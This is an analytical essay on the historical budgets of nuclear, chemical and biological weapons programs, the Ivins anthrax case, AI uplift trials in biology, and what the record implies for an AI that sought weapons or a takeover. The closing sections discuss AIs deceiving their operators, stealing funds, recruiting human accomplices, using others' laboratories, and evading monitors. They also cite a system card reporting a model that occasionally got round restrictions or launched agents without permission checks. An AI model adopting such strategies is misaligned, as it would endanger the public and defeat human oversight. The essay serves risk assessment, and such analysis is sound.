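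### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

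If the FBI was right, Ivins himself paid only for envelopes, stamps and the drive to a postbox in New Jersey. The government had already paid for the laboratory, the equipment, the collection of bacteria and his decades of experience. It had also given him cover, because a scientist with clearance to work on anthrax has a legitimate reason to be in the building. His spending was close to the pure marginal cost of an attack, so it is almost useless for estimating what an outsider would have had to spend.

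The scientific evidence was less conclusive than the government had claimed. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, partly by comparing genetic variants. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with that flask but did not prove the link, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. It also found no sound basis for estimating how much time or skill preparing the spores had taken. The committee did not examine the rest of the evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

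These reservations weaken the case against one man more than they weaken the point about cost. The committee agreed that the letters contained a known laboratory strain, so the sender benefited from someone else's earlier work. But a sender who was not an insider might have had substantial expenses beyond postage.

### Can cover be bought?

An outsider can estimate the cost of some of what states supplied, such as the interest on the silver, the wages of the prisoners and the market value of the land. In the American and Soviet cases, these sums were small compared with the recorded budgets. Court orders that take effect overnight and the right to turn away an inspector are much harder to price, because nobody sells them openly.

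The gap between the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates for secret and open nuclear programs is the cost of hiding from other governments when the builder already has its own country. It doesn't measure what cover would cost a builder without one.

On one view, then, a weapons program needs cover, and no amount of money can buy it. A rich group can rent a building, but the police of the country where it stands can still enter. Aum's case supports this view, since its remaining money did not save it once the police were determined to act.

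The reply is that a buyer does not need everything a state has, and can get parts of it elsewhere.

| Source of cover | What it has supplied | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Bribed or sympathetic officials | Aum's military recruits warned it of a raid | They could not stop the police for long |
| Front companies | A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for A.Q. Khan's network, apparently without knowing their purpose | Western intelligence agencies got inside the network |
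| A willing host state | Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question Khan | It also made him confess on television, by his account |

Bribery can delay discovery, but every official who takes a bribe is another possible witness. Front companies hide purchases well but are much worse at hiding a large plant. A host state comes closest to providing the protection that a state gives its own program. Pakistan kept protecting Khan even after the world knew what he had done, but he had earned that protection as a national hero, and there is no sign that he could have bought it. A host would also want a say in what the weapons were for, and could withdraw its protection if a more important ally objected.

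A group needs more cover the longer it has to stay hidden and the more it has to build. If the FBI's account is right, most stages of the work on the anthrax letters required a few unobserved evenings, while an enrichment plant would have to go unnoticed for years. Money can probably buy enough cover for a small, quick project, but there is no clear case on record of a private group hiding a large one without a government's help. An AI system could hide its identity behind companies and hired staff, but the police could still arrest the staff and search their buildings.

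## Was money what held weapons programs back?

George Tenet, a former CIA director, claimed that with a hundred million dollars "you can be your own nuclear power". That is very roughly $150 million in 2025 dollars. The political scientist Jacques Hymans quotes the claim in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) and rejects it. Libya paid A.Q. Khan's network about that much and never got a working plant.

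Tenet's claim implies that money is the binding constraint, the shortage that limits a program. A budget alone rarely shows whether this is true, because a program that spends little may be short of money or may have nothing useful to spend it on.

### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence that money held a program back would be that it stopped for lack of funds while its scientists were still making progress. If a rich program failed, that suggests something other than money held it back, though an even bigger budget might have saved it. A poor program that succeeded had enough money, but with more it might have finished years earlier.

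A program's constraints also change over time. The Soviet bomb project was short of uranium at first and of working plants later. Programs can sometimes use money to fix other shortages, by hiring foreign experts or buying finished equipment. A useful test of whether money held a program back is therefore whether an extra billion dollars would have brought the weapon much sooner.

### The cases side by side

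The table gives costs in 2025 dollars, many of which are very uncertain. The durations of the nuclear programs come from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, which lists 17 projects using other scholars' data. He counts from the political decision to build a bomb until the first successful test or working weapon, or until the state gave up.

| Program | Cost, 2025 dollars | Duration | Staff | Outcome |
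|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear | $35 billion | 3 years | 125,000 at peak | Bombs used in 1945 |
| Soviet Union, nuclear | No reliable total | 4 years | Over 600,000 in 1951 | First test in 1949 |
| Israel, nuclear | $3 billion to $3.7 billion, from an unverified note | 9 to 15 years | No reliable figure | Weapons |
| Pakistan, nuclear | $11 billion or less, up to $38 billion | 18 years | About 12,000 scientists and engineers | Weapons |
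| North Korea, nuclear | $1.5 billion to $9.2 billion by 2013 | 29 years | About 3,000 specialists | First successful test in 2009 |
| Iraq, nuclear | $2.4 billion to $24 billion | 9 years | 8,000 to 27,000 | No weapon |
| Libya, nuclear | At least $175 million, for purchases from Khan | 33 years | No reliable figure | No weapon |
| Iraq, chemical | No accepted figure | About 10 years | No accepted figure | Thousands killed |
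| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | $22 million to $66 million for one plant | About 2 years | About 100 at the plant | 22 killed |
| United States, biological | $7 billion to $9 billion | 27 years | About 4,000 in 1945 | Small arsenal, never used |
| Soviet Union, biological | Several billion, up to $95 billion | 64 years, mostly small until the 1970s | 60,000 to 70,000 at peak | Large stockpile |
| Iraq, biological | About $200 million for the last five years | 17 years, with a gap | No accepted figure | Weapons filled, never used |
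| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | No sourced total | 5 years, with a gap | No reliable figure | No known deaths |

Among the successful nuclear programs, the two largest were the fastest. North Korea probably spent the least per year and took the longest. This is some evidence that spending more speeds up a program, but the United States and the Soviet Union already had far more scientists and factories when they started. South Africa, which is on Hymans's list but has no cost estimate here, took only five years from 1974.

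Iraq is the most important failure in the table, and its budget is in dispute. Hymans says it spent roughly $1 billion (about $2.5 billion to $3 billion in 2025 dollars). That is probably too low, because Albright puts the cost of enrichment alone at more than $1 billion. Even the low figure is close to the figure for Israel, but Israel had a willing seller in France, so the same sum may not have been enough for Iraq.

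A small economy did not rule out a bomb. Joshua Pollack's *Bombs and Dollars* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) lists the economic output of ten states in the year each first had, or could have had, a nuclear device. Israel's was the smallest, at $16.8 billion in 1967 (about $41 billion in 2025 dollars), followed by North Korea's, at $25.3 billion in 2006 (about $62 billion). The American economy in 1945 was almost a hundred times the size of Israel's in 1967. Pollack concludes that resources "are not the key".

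The bomb still cost a small country much more relative to its economy. If the Israeli note is genuine, Israel's program cost 7 to 9 percent of one year's output, spread over about a decade. The Manhattan Project cost the United States under 1 percent of one year's output.

### What can 17 projects show?

All seven projects on Hymans's list that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Iran's project was unfinished when he wrote.

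This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the probability that all seven early projects succeeded would be about 1 in 160. But too much changed around 1970 for the list to show which changes mattered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year, governments later tightened export controls, and poorer countries began starting projects.

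Hymans calls all lists of past projects "quite unreliable" because states hide their work and scholars disagree about what counts as a serious attempt. He removed Argentina from his starting list and added Yugoslavia and Syria. He says other lists show the same trend.

A more serious problem for judging the role of money is that the list includes only states that decided to build a bomb, so it omits any government that gave up the idea as soon as it saw the price. Pollack's list is narrower still, since it contains only successes. Neither list can show how many countries the cost deterred, though both include some fairly poor countries.

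There are fewer chemical and biological cases, and both non-state programs in the table belonged to the same sect. These cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that enough money guarantees a weapon, but are not sufficient to estimate the odds of success at a given budget.

### Did politicians ruin the projects they paid for?

Hymans argues that political interference with scientists explains much of the slowdown. He thinks a project runs well if its leaders give scientists and engineers ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Technical decisions then follow expert judgement rather than orders or ideology.

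He argues that how well a project is managed depends on the kind of state running it. Strong institutions make it hard for politicians to meddle in technical work. Under what political scientists call neopatrimonial rule, where one "big man" governs through personal loyalty, meddling is easy and officials expect it. A ruler there who badly wants a bomb may harm the project more than an indifferent one would. Most early projects were in developed countries with strong institutions, while most later ones were in developing countries without them.

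Hymans rejects money as a rival explanation. The states that built the bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 in 1990 dollars when they started (about $9,300 in 2025 dollars), against $5,520 (about $13,600) for those that failed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because income per head measures how developed a country is, not how much its government can spend. China was very poor per head in 1964 but had one of the larger economies on Pollack's list.

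China is also Hymans's best example of good management. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put technical skill ahead of political loyalty and said his job was to serve the experts. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting the project and three years ahead of its target. Two years later, Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted science throughout the country. Hymans thinks that under a merely competent manager, China would not have tested a bomb before then and would probably have waited at least another decade.

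His main example of bad management is Iraq. According to a 2013 review from the Carnegie Endowment, he thinks the program was making slow progress until Hussein Kamel took it over in 1987.

Other scholars admire the book but doubt that management explains so much. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani puts more weight on Iraq's weak industry and shortage of trained people. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, notes that the Soviet Union built its bomb quickly under a system that should have produced bad management.

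Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but "are not destiny". He accepted Kampani's summary that neopatrimonial rule is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure. Other causes could therefore matter a lot, and money could have helped with some of them, for example by paying to train engineers abroad. His definition of good management also starts with ample resources, so money is not irrelevant in his theory.

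Kampani's most useful point may be that political leaders cannot easily judge whether their experts are right, and that secrecy removes the outside reviewers who could tell them. A larger budget does not solve this problem and may let a bad project run longer.

### Why does experience matter so much in biology?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, studied the archives, and concluded that programs rarely got the results they expected "whatever the magnitude of investment". She thinks the greatest barrier is a lack of specialised knowledge. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work relies heavily on tacit knowledge.

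Organisation matters because people learn such practical skill from one another. A government can hire hundreds of qualified scientists, but they will learn little from their colleagues if it keeps them in separate secret groups or moves them every few years. In a 2012 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even a program with the right information and expertise could fail for such reasons. According to a 2024 summary of her views from George Mason University, experience in civilian biology does not easily carry over to weapons, and new tools, including AI, create problems that need new expertise. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so her judgement about them may no longer hold.

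Her argument is strongest for the late Soviet program, whose costly genetic engineering added nothing to the stockpile. More money would hardly have helped.

Her argument is less convincing as a claim that money made little difference at any level. Both superpowers produced working weapons, even if they got less than they wanted, and the Soviet Union could not have made hundreds of tons of material without large factories. Her witnesses also had some reason to stress how rare their skills were. But Aum's failures with biological weapons fit her account, since the sect had money and graduates but very little relevant experience.

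### A bomb on paper

One experiment shows how much of a nuclear program remains once people know how to design a bomb. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might want a bomb. Three physicists took part, and after about three person-years of work they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently thought was credible. The government has released only a heavily censored final report, so outsiders cannot check that verdict.

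Nobody built the weapon, and the physicists did not have to produce fissile material, run a factory or hide from anyone. They also had the laboratory's computers and technical staff, which a poor country might not have had.

The experiment is good evidence that three capable people could cheaply do, at least on paper, design work that had once needed a famous laboratory. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went to making fissile material, and only a small share went to design. Iraq had thousands of staff and never made enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

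### The evidence that economic strength matters

Statistical studies compare many countries over many years. They include countries that never tried to build a bomb, which avoids part of the selection problem in Hymans's list. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) examined separately which states started nuclear weapons programs and which acquired the weapons. Security threats helped to explain both outcomes, along with technological capability for starting a program and economic capability for acquiring weapons.

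Later work also supports the view that capacity matters. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that states were more likely to get nuclear weapons if more advanced states had given them sensitive nuclear help. *Research*, Kaplow's overview of his publications, describes his study with Robert Brown of the civilian assistance the IAEA gives its members. It found that states that received help with producing or handling nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons, possibly because the help made a program cheaper.

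These findings count against the idea that only management matters, but they do not show that a lack of money held programs back. A country with a strong economy has universities, engineers and factories as well as tax revenue, and the studies cannot easily separate their effects. Foreign help supplies skill as well as equipment. The studies also draw on the same few countries that built bombs, however many years of data they use, and Scott Sagan warns in his review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, that the records are uncertain and incomplete. Kaplow's own 2024 study found that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so a result based mainly on the early nuclear age may not hold now.

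R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges for enriching uranium, even without foreign help. He studied the history of about twenty national programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

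Hymans finds that bomb projects became slower during this same period. Both findings can be true, because many of the countries Kemp studied, such as Sweden and Italy, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Once most capable countries had chosen not to build one, those still trying were more likely to be badly run. Part of the slowdown may therefore be due to which countries were still trying, rather than to bombs becoming harder to build.

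Kemp also agrees with Hymans that a state must still know how to run a research program, and that this remains difficult. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. His argument implies that a competent state needs less money and foreign help than before, so a lack of money is less likely to hold states back.

### Did any program stop because of its cost?

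None of the six failed projects on Hymans's list clearly failed for lack of money. War ended Iraq's project, and an Israeli air strike in 2007 destroyed what was probably Syria's secret reactor. Libya gave up after Western governments intercepted a shipment. South Korea stopped under American pressure. Yugoslavia had lost many of its best scientists to jobs abroad. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil came to feel less need for a bomb.

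Cost mattered more to countries that never fully committed to building a bomb. Sweden studied building one for years and dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces would have had to give up conventional weapons to pay for it. American protection and the new treaty also influenced the decision. Hymans leaves Sweden off his list because he thinks it was only exploring the possibility, so the list omits one of the best examples of money holding a country back.

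Governments have also cut back delivery systems over cost. Britain, which already had the bomb, cancelled its Blue Streak missile in 1960, partly because it had become so expensive, and later bought American missiles instead.

Israel might have stopped too if private donors had not helped Ben-Gurion keep the reactor out of the ordinary budget. Money probably constrained the project in its first years, even though the country could afford the total cost.

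### A different answer for each weapon

For nuclear weapons, money has mattered mainly because a program has a high minimum cost. The cheapest successful programs seem to have cost at least a few billion 2025 dollars, and some governments probably decided not to spend that much. Among the governments that did pay, shortages of fissile material, poor management and foreign interference explain the failures better than a lack of funds. An extra billion dollars would probably have done little for Libya, which could not use the equipment it had already bought. The money might have helped North Korea, whose program was small and slow, but sanctions limited what the country could buy. A private group with Aum's fortune could not have afforded the minimum cost.

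Money probably did not hold back either of the chemical programs in the table. Iraq made enough chemical weapons to supply a long war, almost certainly for far less than it spent on its nuclear program. Aum did not run out of money, but a lack of skill, poor management and the police limited what it could do. These are only two programs, but any state and some private groups could afford what they cost.

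For biological weapons, skill and organisation seem to have mattered more than money, though the evidence is weaker. The Soviet and American programs had plenty of staff but disappointing results. Aum's biologists failed on a small budget, but nobody has shown that the budget was the reason. Money did determine how much a state could produce, because large factories are expensive. The results of biological programs are also harder to judge than those of nuclear or chemical programs. A nuclear test shows that a bomb works, and Iraq's chemical weapons had visible effects in battle, but most of the biological weapons in the table were never tested in a comparable way.

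## How much money would an AI need, judging by these budgets?

The known costs of weapons programs come from human organisations, nearly all of them governments. People who accept these figures can still disagree about what they imply for an AI system.

### Three ways to read the record

Some people think these budgets show that an AI would face a high barrier. Every country that built a bomb had to pay for heavy industry, and Libya could not use even the equipment it had bought. On this view, an AI would need billions of dollars before it had a single weapon, and would have to spend them through suppliers and staff whom intelligence agencies could watch, as they watched A.Q. Khan's.

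Others think the budgets overstate what an AI would need. The United States spent most of its nuclear weapons money on an arsenal and the forces to deliver it. The Manhattan Project paid extra for speed and for methods it might not have needed. All the programs competed for a small number of experts, whereas an AI can be copied. Holden Karnofsky estimates in his Cold Takes essay that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The estimate assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

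Some people think the budgets understate the cost because they leave out what governments got for free, such as territory and an army. An AI has neither, and it cannot sign a lease in its own name or move equipment itself. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need. Two of them, control of the physical systems that create the threat and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, have no market price.

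All three views could be partly right. An AI might not need a fleet of bombers but still be unable to build a factory without a country to host it. How much each point matters depends on the weapon. This is easiest to test for nuclear weapons, because the Manhattan Project's accounts show where the money went.

### If the experts had worked for free

The project cost $1,889.6 million, including $74.1 million for Los Alamos, which designed the weapons, and $69.7 million for research and development elsewhere.

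(74.1 + 69.7) ÷ 1,889.6 = 7.6 percent

If both items had been free, the bomb would have cost about $32 billion in 2025 dollars, about $2.6 billion (7.6 percent) less than it did.

This saving is overstated in one respect, because the accounts class half of the Los Alamos spending and 91 percent of the research line as plant, and free advice would not replace buildings. It also leaves out the many engineers and skilled operators who worked at Oak Ridge and Hanford, whose costs are counted under those sites. Even if all research had been free, including its buildings, and every plant had run without wages, power or raw materials, about two-thirds of the money, or $23 billion in 2025 dollars, would still have gone on construction and other one-off costs.

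The best itemised estimate for North Korea looks similar. The anonymous expert who put its program at $6.58 billion in 2012 attributed $310 million of that, or about 5 percent, to research.

Expertise can also save money by improving decisions. Better engineers might have avoided some of the overruns at the main plants, and the project could have skipped uranium enrichment if its leaders had known that plutonium would be enough for a first bomb. But anyone can now learn that from a history book, so that saving doesn't require an AI. Weapon design had also become much cheaper by the end of the 1960s, judging by the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists designed a bomb on paper. An AI would therefore save less on design than the 7.6 percent suggests.

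AI expertise costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices the company's newest models at $40 per million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to pay for its computing power or take it from somebody, but either way the cost would be tiny compared with that of an enrichment plant.

Even with cheap expertise, most of the industrial cost of a nuclear weapon would remain. Cheap, capable robots could eventually reduce the cost of construction, but the builder would still need a site, materials and a long time without interruption.

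### Why might biological weapons be different?

Some writers on AI and the spread of weapons argue that free technical help would remove most of the cost of a biological program, but would leave a nuclear program with the physical costs of enrichment and manufacturing. They think private groups can already afford a biological laboratory and lack only the understanding. They usually cite Aum, which they say had money but failed through ignorance.

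The Office of Technology Assessment ranked biological weapons far below nuclear ones in cost, which supports part of this argument. No biological program left accounts detailed enough to repeat the Manhattan Project calculation, so nobody can say what share of the cost went to expertise. The argument can also be overstated, as in the claim that better technical advice would have made Aum's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. For the subway attack, that claim is close to the most pessimistic expert view. Aum's biological weapons killed nobody, so there is no death toll to multiply, and Bleek doubted that removing a single obstacle would have been enough.

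The argument also assumes that an AI can supply the missing knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case rests on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together routine laboratory skills and expert judgement. They and four colleagues work at SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They say that people can learn routine skills in weeks or months, and that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022. They accept that expert judgement, such as working out why something new has gone wrong, takes years to develop and is a real barrier.

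The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Jia and colleagues are writing about the simplest forms of misuse, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied governments that wanted dependable weapons and employed plenty of trained biologists. If the distinction holds, an AI could buy the routine skill, which many people have, but would have to supply the scarcer judgement itself.

### What happened when novices had AI help?

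METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score on written questions does not show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory. Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI than without it.

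*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial that an AI developer ran before releasing a model.

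| Study | Design | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, with the internet alone or with mid-2025 AI models as well | 5.2% with AI completed the main series of tasks, against 6.6% without, which is no significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer for up to 13 hours, with or without AI | Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
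| Reflection | A few novices wrote plans with the new model or with another company's | No statistically significant result |

The laboratory result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Only nine of the 153 people finished, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made success less likely. But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

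In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute the gap between the laboratory and the computer at least partly to wrong advice from the models, rather than to hands-on skill alone. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that such advice was common. On one task, only 29 people in the AI group had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded, a far better rate than the trial's overall results would suggest. They report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

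This suggests that hands-on skill is a lower barrier than it seemed when the trial came out, but nobody has rerun the trial with current models to measure how much lower. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find greater uplift.

All these trials study a person who gets help from an AI, whereas an AI that sought a weapon would direct people who did the physical work. The difference could be important, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices did worse partly because they did not know what to ask. An AI directing the work would not have that problem, though it would depend on what its helpers noticed and reported. The figure for that arrangement could be higher or lower than 1.4.

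The laboratory trial also leaves out most of what a budget covers. It measured the skill of participants who chose from materials already in stock, in a laboratory that somebody else had paid to equip. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could have set up a working laboratory of their own.

Forecasters seem to think that the other barriers would still matter if skill became easy to acquire. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their collective guess that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling, rather than a fivefold increase, in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

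### What do developers say about current models?

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes with some uncertainty that the model crossed the first threshold but not the second.

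The same document calls rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. That fits the history of the Soviet and American biological programs, which had money and staff but still got disappointing results.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on an exercise in which teams used it for research. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card describes the model as very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which details matter.

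Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would have met that threshold. Anthropic is also evaluating its own model, although a company that wanted only to reassure customers would probably not have announced that its models had crossed the first threshold.

In June, Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. The company therefore expects AI help to be valuable to people who already have money. If so, AI would let them do more with the same budget, but they would still need funding.

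Other evidence from 2026 shows more progress in knowledge than in practical work. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models better at answering biology questions, but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish. OpenAI similarly says that progress in research in general has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can check ideas without physical experiments. Most advances in biology depend on laboratory work.

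If AI replaces scarce experts, money could matter more than it used to, because a biological program that no longer lacked skill might then lack money for facilities.

### How much money could an AI get?

There seems to be no reliable public total for how much money AI agents have earned or stolen. Much of what they earn would belong to the companies and people who run them. To pay for a weapon, an AI would have to control the money itself and spend it without the people who run it finding out.

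The case that an AI could get rich is therefore theoretical. Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes essay, expects that each AI could have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, programmer or financial trader. He thinks a large population of them could build an economy at least as big as the human one, which would be enough to fund any program in the table below. But he is describing a world in which AIs work throughout the economy, and by then other dangers might matter more than an AI's weapons budget.

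What people have raised or stolen gives a sense of scale.

| Sum | Order of magnitude, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant | Tens of millions |
| Private donations for Israel's reactor, 1958–60 | Hundreds of millions |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 | Billions |
| The cheapest successful nuclear programs | Billions |
| The Manhattan Project | Tens of billions |

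An AI as good at theft as North Korea's hackers could steal about as much as the cheapest nuclear programs cost. Current models are strong at this kind of work, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 was its most capable model so far at cybersecurity. But North Korea's hackers have a government to shelter them and brokers to cash out the stolen cryptocurrency. Even so, companies quickly froze nearly $2.7 billion of the $6.36 billion taken from Binance in October 2026, a theft the FBI attributes to North Korea.

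Tens of millions of dollars looks much easier to raise. Successful small businesses earn that much, and so did Aum, a religious sect with a chain of computer shops. An AI that could keep its earnings and tried to copy Aum's chemical program would probably have less trouble getting the money than finding people to do the work and a place where the police would leave them alone.

### Accomplices and host states

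In the Cold Takes essay, AIs win human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. These allies would officially own the property they acquired, so the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger.

Past programs give a mixed picture of how well this would work. A.Q. Khan's network apparently fooled at least one supplier, but three of its members ended up working for the CIA. Aum's followers stayed loyal because they believed in Asahara, so an AI could not assume that people it had bribed or frightened would be as reliable.

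The number of people needed also varies widely. About 100 members built and ran Aum's plant, while North Korea's nuclear program, one of the smallest to succeed, reportedly used about 3,000 specialists. Nobody has shown that a private organisation could keep a secret among thousands of employees for ten years, however much it paid them.

Keeping the staff ignorant would reduce the number of possible witnesses, but people who do not know the aim of their work cannot warn that it is going wrong. An AI might partly make up for this by coordinating the whole project itself, though that is a guess, since no known project has worked this way.

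A government could solve several problems at once for an AI, because it has land, police, legal authority and workers. Karnofsky mentions that AIs might make a deal with one. But a government that wanted nuclear weapons would mainly need the AI's expertise and would expect to keep the weapons, so the AI might help build an expensive arsenal that it couldn't use.

Such a partnership might still be the most realistic way for AI to make a nuclear weapon more likely. A ruler with a competent AI adviser might spot failures like those Saddam Hussein's scientists hid from him. The country would still have to spend as much on industrial plant, but it would waste less money. The adviser could also mislead the ruler, who would be no better at checking its advice than Saddam was at checking what his scientists told him.

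### Facilities that somebody else has paid for

The most serious objection to using budgets at all is that an AI might not have to buy anything. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender spent little more than postage, because the Army had already paid for the laboratory. An AI that helped run a laboratory, a factory or a military network could also use equipment that others had paid for. Karnofsky imagines AIs that appear to work hard for a company while using its computers for their own purposes.

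The objection is strongest for biological weapons, because so many civilian laboratories exist. It applies partly to chemical weapons, since most of the equipment has ordinary industrial uses. Nuclear weapons are harder to obtain this way because governments guard fissile material closely and far fewer places hold it.

An AI's lack of hands could also matter less as laboratories automate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. An outside company, Sequitur Research, ran the test in simulation with harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out the breakages and odd results that slow real laboratory work, and a model that did well would still need access to someone's laboratory machines.

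Whether a current AI could hide such work depends partly on its ability and partly on its behaviour. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception, but in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it checked, the model got round a restriction or started other AI agents without permission checks. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Monitoring could miss a model that hides well, so these findings are only partly reassuring.

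Where the objection holds, how much money an AI has matters very little. The access that owners of laboratories and weapons give to AI systems matters more, and historical budgets don't measure it.

### An attack is not a takeover

A mass-casualty attack, which kills a large number of people, would have a very different cost from a takeover, which puts an AI or a group of AIs in lasting control. An attack could also make a takeover less likely. Karnofsky's essay is about takeover, which he defines as humans being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

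After the subway attack, police ended Aum's weapons programs within months. An AI that carried out an attack would probably face a similar response, including the shutdown of the computers it ran on. It would also depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, so a very deadly attack could leave it unable to keep running. The ability to survive without humans is another of the four requirements that Vermeer lists in Scientific American, and the last is that the AI adopt extinction as a goal.

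His team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, which is a narrower question than either of these. They expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Their findings on nuclear war mostly matched that expectation, since even an AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. They judged a pandemic a plausible threat, though an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but could not be ruled out, and that an AI would need all four capabilities to succeed.

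Some critics reply that a takeover would come before any mass killing. An AI already in control could take as long as it liked and order people to do the work, so it would not need one decisive weapon or a secret plan. If they are right, the AI would not need to pay for a weapon before taking over, and mass killing would be easier afterward.

A takeover by force would involve many of the costs that a single attack avoids. In the Cold Takes essay, AIs set up a headquarters and acquire enough destructive power that humans hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Deterring an attack this way requires reliable weapons, a way to deliver them and years of upkeep. The submarines and forty years of maintenance that seemed irrelevant to a lone attacker are closer to what these AIs would need. North Korea, which already has territory, spends about $656 million a year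 on its nuclear weapons, by ICAN's very uncertain estimate.

An AI takeover might not involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks the most likely path is that humans create huge numbers of AIs because they are profitable, and put them to work in companies, vehicles and armed forces. The AIs would behave well until they saw a chance to act together. In that case, people would have paid for nearly everything the AIs needed and recorded it as ordinary business investment.
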